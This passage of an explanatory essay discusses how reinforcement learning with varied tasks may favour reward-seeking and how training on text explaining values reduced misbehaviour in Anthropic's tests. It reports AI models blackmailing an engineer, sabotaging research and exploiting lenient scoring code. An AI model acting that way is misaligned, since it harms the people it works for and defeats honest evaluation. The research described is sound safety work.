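| 2 | 20 | 40 | About 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | About 1,000 |

With one kind of task, the specific habit and the general habit grow equally, and the general one remains negligible. With four kinds, each specific habit grows in only a quarter of the rounds, while the general habit grows in all of them. *Physics of RL* reports a similar effect in a toy model, where enough task variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very unlikely.

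But working out what the user wants is also a general habit, and it would get the same 40 doublings if every score matched the user's wishes. The argument gives a reason to expect reward-seeking rather than good intentions only if reward-seeking starts with more influence or earns higher scores, as it would when scoring code accepts wrong answers. The fidelity of the scoring code therefore affects both the goals a model learns and the answers it gives in training.

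Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that inoculation prompting could help. This means telling the model during training that an exploit is acceptable, so that the model can use it without learning to disobey.

### Teaching reasons

Developers can also train a model on text that explains how it should behave and why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. These are the average rates of misbehaviour after different kinds of training:

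| Training text | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional text | None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Although the advice data put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI, it worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases while using about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on it also had the best overall score in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

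The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

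A filter had kept only cases in which the AI resisted the temptation in both sets of training text, so a verifier that checked for resistance would have passed everything in both. The difference between 15% and 3% came from the explanations, which gave the model a reason it could apply to other cases. A pass-or-fail verdict would have left that reason out.

This work did not directly compare words with scoring code. Most of the experiments trained the model to imitate text, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same situations with suitable rewards. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness led to broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), but the effects on other models were much weaker.

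The evidence suggests that words are useful for specifying goals that should hold outside the scored tasks, because they can state a principle and the reasons for it. But a short instruction may not be enough. Anthropic used millions of tokens of dialogues, documents and stories, and even after training on that much text, a model could learn to recite a principle without acting on it. The model also has to interpret the principle in each new case, so developers still need tests that differ from the training text to find out what it has learned.
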